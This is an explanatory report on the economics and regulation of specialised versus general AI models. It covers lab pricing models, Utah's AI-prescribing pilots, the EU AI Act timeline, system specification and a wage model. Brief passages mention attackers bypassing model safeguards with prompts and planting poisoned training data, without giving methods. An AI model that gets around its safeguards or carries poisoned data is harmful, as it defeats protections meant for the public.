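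Other companies download an open model and adapt it themselves. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Adaptation is therefore common, but the count doesn't measure how many of these versions anyone uses or how much money they make.

Renting leaves the specialist dependent on the laboratory. Xu and colleagues analyse this dependence with a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, a laboratory chooses its fee and its openness, meaning how much information and how many tools it publishes to help customers adapt its AI. A customer adapts the AI and learns its strengths and quirks, which makes further work with it cheaper. In the second period, a rival laboratory offers an alternative. The customer's experience is a reason to stay, but the published tools may make it easier to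 switch. The first laboratory's best strategy depends on how much customers learn that is useful only with its own AI.

| Learning specific to the laboratory's AI | Fee | Openness | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Full | Earn as much as possible before the customer leaves |
| Moderate | High | Restricted | Make switching harder |
| Strong | Low | Greater, but still partial | Encourage heavy use, so that experience keeps the customer |

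If a government requires full openness, a laboratory using the low-fee strategy may no longer be able to keep its customers, so it raises its fee while it still has them. Customers then adapt the AI less, even though it is easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that the harm from the higher fee can outweigh the benefit of openness, but that it can disappear if customers can take their experience with them when they switch. A specialist that has invested in its own data and test questions is therefore in a stronger position than one that has mainly learned how to word instructions for a particular model.

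Qian and colleagues also built a mathematical model of one laboratory whose customers are two competing specialised firms. As computing becomes cheaper, the laboratory and the public gain, but the two firms may earn less. Earlier research suggests one possible reason: cheaper technology can draw rivals into spending more to compete on quality. Neither analysis measures actual profits, but both allow for a market full of specialised products in which the makers of general models take much of the profit.

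### Approval for a stated purpose

Regulators often approve products for a particular use, which helps companies that build for only one. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally tells the Food and Drug Administration what the device is for, and the agency judges the evidence for that use. If the agency clears a program to find broken wrists in X-rays, the maker cannot sell it for finding lung tumours without more evidence. A general model has no single purpose, so its developer would have to name each medical use and provide evidence for it.

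The more purposes a system has, the more evidence its maker needs to show that it is reliable. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a system is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. The maker can show this with 299 randomly chosen test cases and no mistakes, because a system that was wrong 1% of the time would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). A system with 50 unrelated purposes would need 299 cases for each, or about 15,000 in total, so a company whose system has one purpose can finish testing and start selling much sooner.

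Payment rules can have a similar effect. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, proposed a separate payment category for clinical software. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that it would start with 21 billing codes for functions such as interpreting heart recordings, predicting fracture risk from CT scans and detecting diabetic eye disease. A hospital could easily bill for a product that does one of these things, but a general model's advice on a difficult case doesn't correspond to any one of them.

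Utah has gone further than most states in letting AI make medical decisions, but it has allowed this one purpose at a time. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla Health has offered an app there that prescribes acne treatments. Patients scan their faces and fill in their medical history, and the AI scores the acne and picks a treatment. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the AI can choose from only eight topical medicines and may not prescribe pills.

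Doctors check less of the work as the pilot proceeds. They review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before a pharmacy receives them, and those for the next 400 afterwards. For later patients, they check a sample of at least 10%. To move to the next stage, the decisions of Nolla's AI must match those of the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a case where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and needs a doctor immediately.

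This is a sensible arrangement for a low-risk treatment, but 100 patients provide little evidence about rare dangers. If five of them were hard stops, an AI that misses 20% of hard stops would still have a 33% chance of catching all five. The state can tolerate this uncertainty because the most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would need far more evidence for drugs that can kill. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected even to the acne pilot. He told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising medicine alone should have to meet the same high standards as people, and that he doubted it could.

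An earlier Utah pilot applied the same principle within one product, an AI from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot covered 190 common medicines, and that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the AI could renew drugs in that class without their review. Good results with blood pressure drugs would therefore not have allowed the AI to renew antidepressants without doctors' review.

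Utah has not certified any of these systems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that accepting a company into its programme does not mean it endorses or approves the company's product. According to Holland & Knight, the state has only agreed not to enforce some of its own rules against a specified service. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue. The FDA took no position on Doctronic's pilot.

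Companies with narrow permission may still want to build broader systems. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla eventually wants an AI that can make a much wider range of medical decisions. Acne is a convenient place to start because mistakes do little harm and the list of treatments is short. If regulators keep approving one use after another, companies could gradually assemble a broad medical system from narrow ones.

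### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general models and for risky uses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring, and classifies other uses as high-risk. These include marking exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and controlling parts of a surgical robot. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

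Developers of general models mainly have to supply information. They must give documentation to the authorities and to companies that build on their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the Act gets this backwards by restricting some specialised models more than general ones, and they blame lobbying by the makers of large models. They compare the Act to a law that gives a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes.

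The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is used for rather than how specialised it is. A program that can only sort job applications is high-risk, and so is a product that uses a general model to sort them. An employer that sets up a general chatbot for this purpose can also take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's maker. The Act imposes no special duties for many specialised systems, such as chess programs.

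The timing also weakens their claim for now. The rules for general models have applied since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

| System | Main duties in December 2026 | Main duties from 2 December 2027 |
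|---|---|---|
| Chess program | None specific to it | None specific to it |
| Specialised program that sorts job applications | The high-risk rules do not apply yet | High-risk rules |
| General model | Rules for general models | Rules for general models |
| Product that uses a general model to sort job applications | The model's developer follows the rules for general models | The product's maker must also follow the high-risk rules |

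In December 2026 the developer of a general model has more duties under the Act than the maker of a specialised program for sorting job applications. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument will be stronger from December 2027, when the maker of the specialised program will have heavier duties than the developer of a general model that could do the same job, unless that developer sells it for that purpose. The law will also be easier to enforce against a product advertised for sorting applications than against a manager who pastes them into a chatbot. A company could therefore gain from leaving its product's purpose vague.

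Medical devices are a partial exception because they already have their own law. De Smedt (2026) writes in *Digital Omnibus On AI* that the amendments agreed in May allow the EU to limit the Act's requirements where equivalent product safety rules already apply. This should spare makers of specialised medical systems from proving the same thing twice. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo still considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the delay has only bought time.

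Much of the cost of complying with such rules is fixed, like the cost of building a specialised model, so it is hardest to recover from a product that people rarely use. Building on a general model does not remove this cost, because each high-risk purpose needs its own assessment. The rules therefore favour popular purposes and large sellers, and may leave rare, high-risk purposes with no willing seller.

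### Systems that people can specify and check

El-Mhamdi and colleagues have a better argument for specialised systems than their reading of the Act. They argue that people can check a system only if they can specify what it should do and what it cannot do safely. One example is SHA-256, which turns any file into a short code that other software can use to detect whether the file has changed. Because it has one precisely defined job, researchers have been able to study it for decades, and a huge amount of other software relies on it.

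A precise job also lets engineers limit the damage from a failure. A program that reads invoices needs only the invoices and a place to put the results, so engineers can deny it access to the internet, the camera and email. An attacker who takes control of it can then do little. An assistant that might need to book a flight, write a program or answer an email requires many more permissions. Engineers can also build a second program to the same specification as the invoice reader and switch to it if the original fails.

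El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that general models are also harder to protect from attack. A model that accepts longer instructions is easier for users to adapt, but it also gives attackers more room to write prompts that bypass its safeguards. A model with more parameters gives attackers more ways to plant harmful examples in its training data without making them stand out from the legitimate ones.

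A narrow task can still be hard to specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete specification for translation, email writing or recommending articles. Some tasks might need more than a million lines of precise rules. People disagree about the right result for others, such as removing hate speech. Airbnb's small model for checking content is very narrow, but engineers can only test it on examples, as they would a general model.

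For such tasks, they recommend specifying who decides and how. Societies have never agreed on the correct punishment for every crime, but constitutions set out how to make and change the laws that courts apply. Researchers have tried something similar with WeBuildAI, software that helps decide who receives donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity all have a say in its decisions. This approach could work for general systems too, so it is not a reason to prefer specialised ones.

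The argument from specification is therefore strongest for tasks with precise rules. Even for these tasks, a general model may write the program, as long as someone checks the program against its specification. The buyer then relies on a narrow, well-tested product and does not need to know everything the general model can do.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can also narrow how people may use a model without reducing its capabilities. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the generally available Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has different safeguards.

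This costs much less than training two models, and it lets the developer sell to the public without giving everyone the same access to dangerous skills. To someone with a legitimate security problem, Fable may seem unable to help when it is only refusing. Nolla's list of eight medicines similarly limits what the app is allowed to prescribe.

Such a restriction gives less protection than a lack of ability. An attacker who gets around Fable's safeguards can use the skills they were meant to block, whereas a chess engine has no ability to help with a cyberattack. But a developer can relax or tighten a restriction without training a new model. Regulators concerned about misuse therefore need to ask how well the safeguards work, while those concerned about mistakes can concentrate on the permitted use.

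### Two kinds of knowledge and workers' pay

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that developers should work on challenges that are "easy for machines and hard for humans" rather than aim to imitate people (2022, quoted in Ide and Talamàs, *The Turing Valley*, 2026). A machine that can do exactly what a worker does makes that worker easier to replace, whereas one with different strengths makes the worker's time more valuable, because the two can do things together that neither could do alone.

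Ide and Talamàs tested this idea with a mathematical model. Each problem has two difficulty scores between 0 and 1, which might represent how much calculation and how much understanding of people it requires. A worker who lacks enough of either kind of knowledge to solve a problem alone may ask a helper, who has to spend time on it. Companies can use machines as workers and people as helpers, or the other way round. Machines are plentiful, so people's time is the scarce resource.

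The results depend on whether people and machines can combine their knowledge. Suppose a machine has the legal knowledge needed for a contract and a person knows what the client wants. If they can share this knowledge, they can write a good contract together. Ide and Talamàs call this superadditive communication. With additive communication, they cannot combine partial answers, so asking for help works only if the helper could solve the whole problem alone.

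When people help machines, competition between employers sets the wage at:

wage = (1/*c*) × P(help is useful, given that a machine asks)

Here *c* is the time it takes to help, as a fraction of the time it takes to attempt a problem, and the wage is measured in solved problems. Suppose people score 0.2 for calculation and 0.8 for understanding people, machines score 0.8 and 0.4, both difficulties are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *c* is 0.5. A machine working alone solves 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of problems and fails at 68%. If partial answers can be combined, a person and a machine together can solve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, or 32 percentage points more. The person's help therefore solves 32/68, or 47%, of the problems the machine fails at alone. Because *c* is 0.5, a person can help twice in the time it takes to attempt one problem, and so earns 0.94 of a solved problem. If each solved problem is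 worth $100, that is $94, compared with $16 for a person working alone.

The table applies Ide and Talamàs's formulas to other machines, with each person in the most valuable role. Pay and earnings are for the time it takes to attempt one problem.

| Machine's scores (calculation, understanding people) | Pay if partial answers can be combined | Pay if they cannot | Earnings of each machine |
|---|---|---|---|
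| 0.8, 0.4 (starting point) | $94 | $27 | $32 |
| 1.0, 0.4 (better where it was strong) | $133 | $31 | $40 |
| 0.8, 0.6 (better where it was weak) | $62 | $32 | $48 |
| 1.0, 1.0 (perfect at both) | $58 | $58 | $100 |
| 1.0, 0.0 (perfect at one, hopeless at the other) | $160 | $32 | $0 |

Making the machine better at calculation raises pay in both cases. It no longer passes people problems that were difficult only because of the calculation. People could not have helped with those anyway, so a larger share of the problems it still passes to them suits their skills.

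Making the machine better at understanding people can lower or raise pay. If partial answers can be combined, pay falls from $94 to $62, because people are no longer needed for problems they used to help the machine solve. If they cannot be combined, people in this example earn more by doing the work themselves and asking the machine for help. A machine with fewer weaknesses can solve more of their problems, so pay rises.

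Ide and Talamàs prove that these results hold more generally. If partial answers can be combined and people are strong enough in one kind of knowledge, labour income is highest when machines are perfect at the other kind and as weak as possible in the first. If partial answers cannot be combined and people are weak enough in one kind, labour income is highest when machines are as good as possible at everything. Brynjolfsson's recommendation therefore depends on how well people and machines can combine partial answers.

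Nobody yet knows which case is more common. Ide and Talamàs point out that studies of people working with AI usually measure the team's overall performance without separating the two kinds of communication. Their model also leaves out some ways AI could affect wages, because it assumes that everyone has the same skills and stays employed, and that the price of what they produce never changes. A worker who has to retrain after losing a job could do much worse than the model predicts.

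Even where uneven machines would be best for workers, companies have little reason to build them. In the model, any improvement in a machine raises total output and the income of the machines' owners. If there are 20 machines for each person and partial answers can be combined, improving the machines from 0.4 to 0.6 at understanding people gains their owners $320 per person, and each person loses about a tenth of that. A developer that held back the improvement to protect wages would lose customers to competitors that released it.

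The machine that is best for workers could not solve a single problem alone, so total output would be $160 per person, compared with $2,058 if machines were perfect at everything. The owners of perfect machines could pay workers more than the $102 they had lost and still be much richer, but competition would not force them to.
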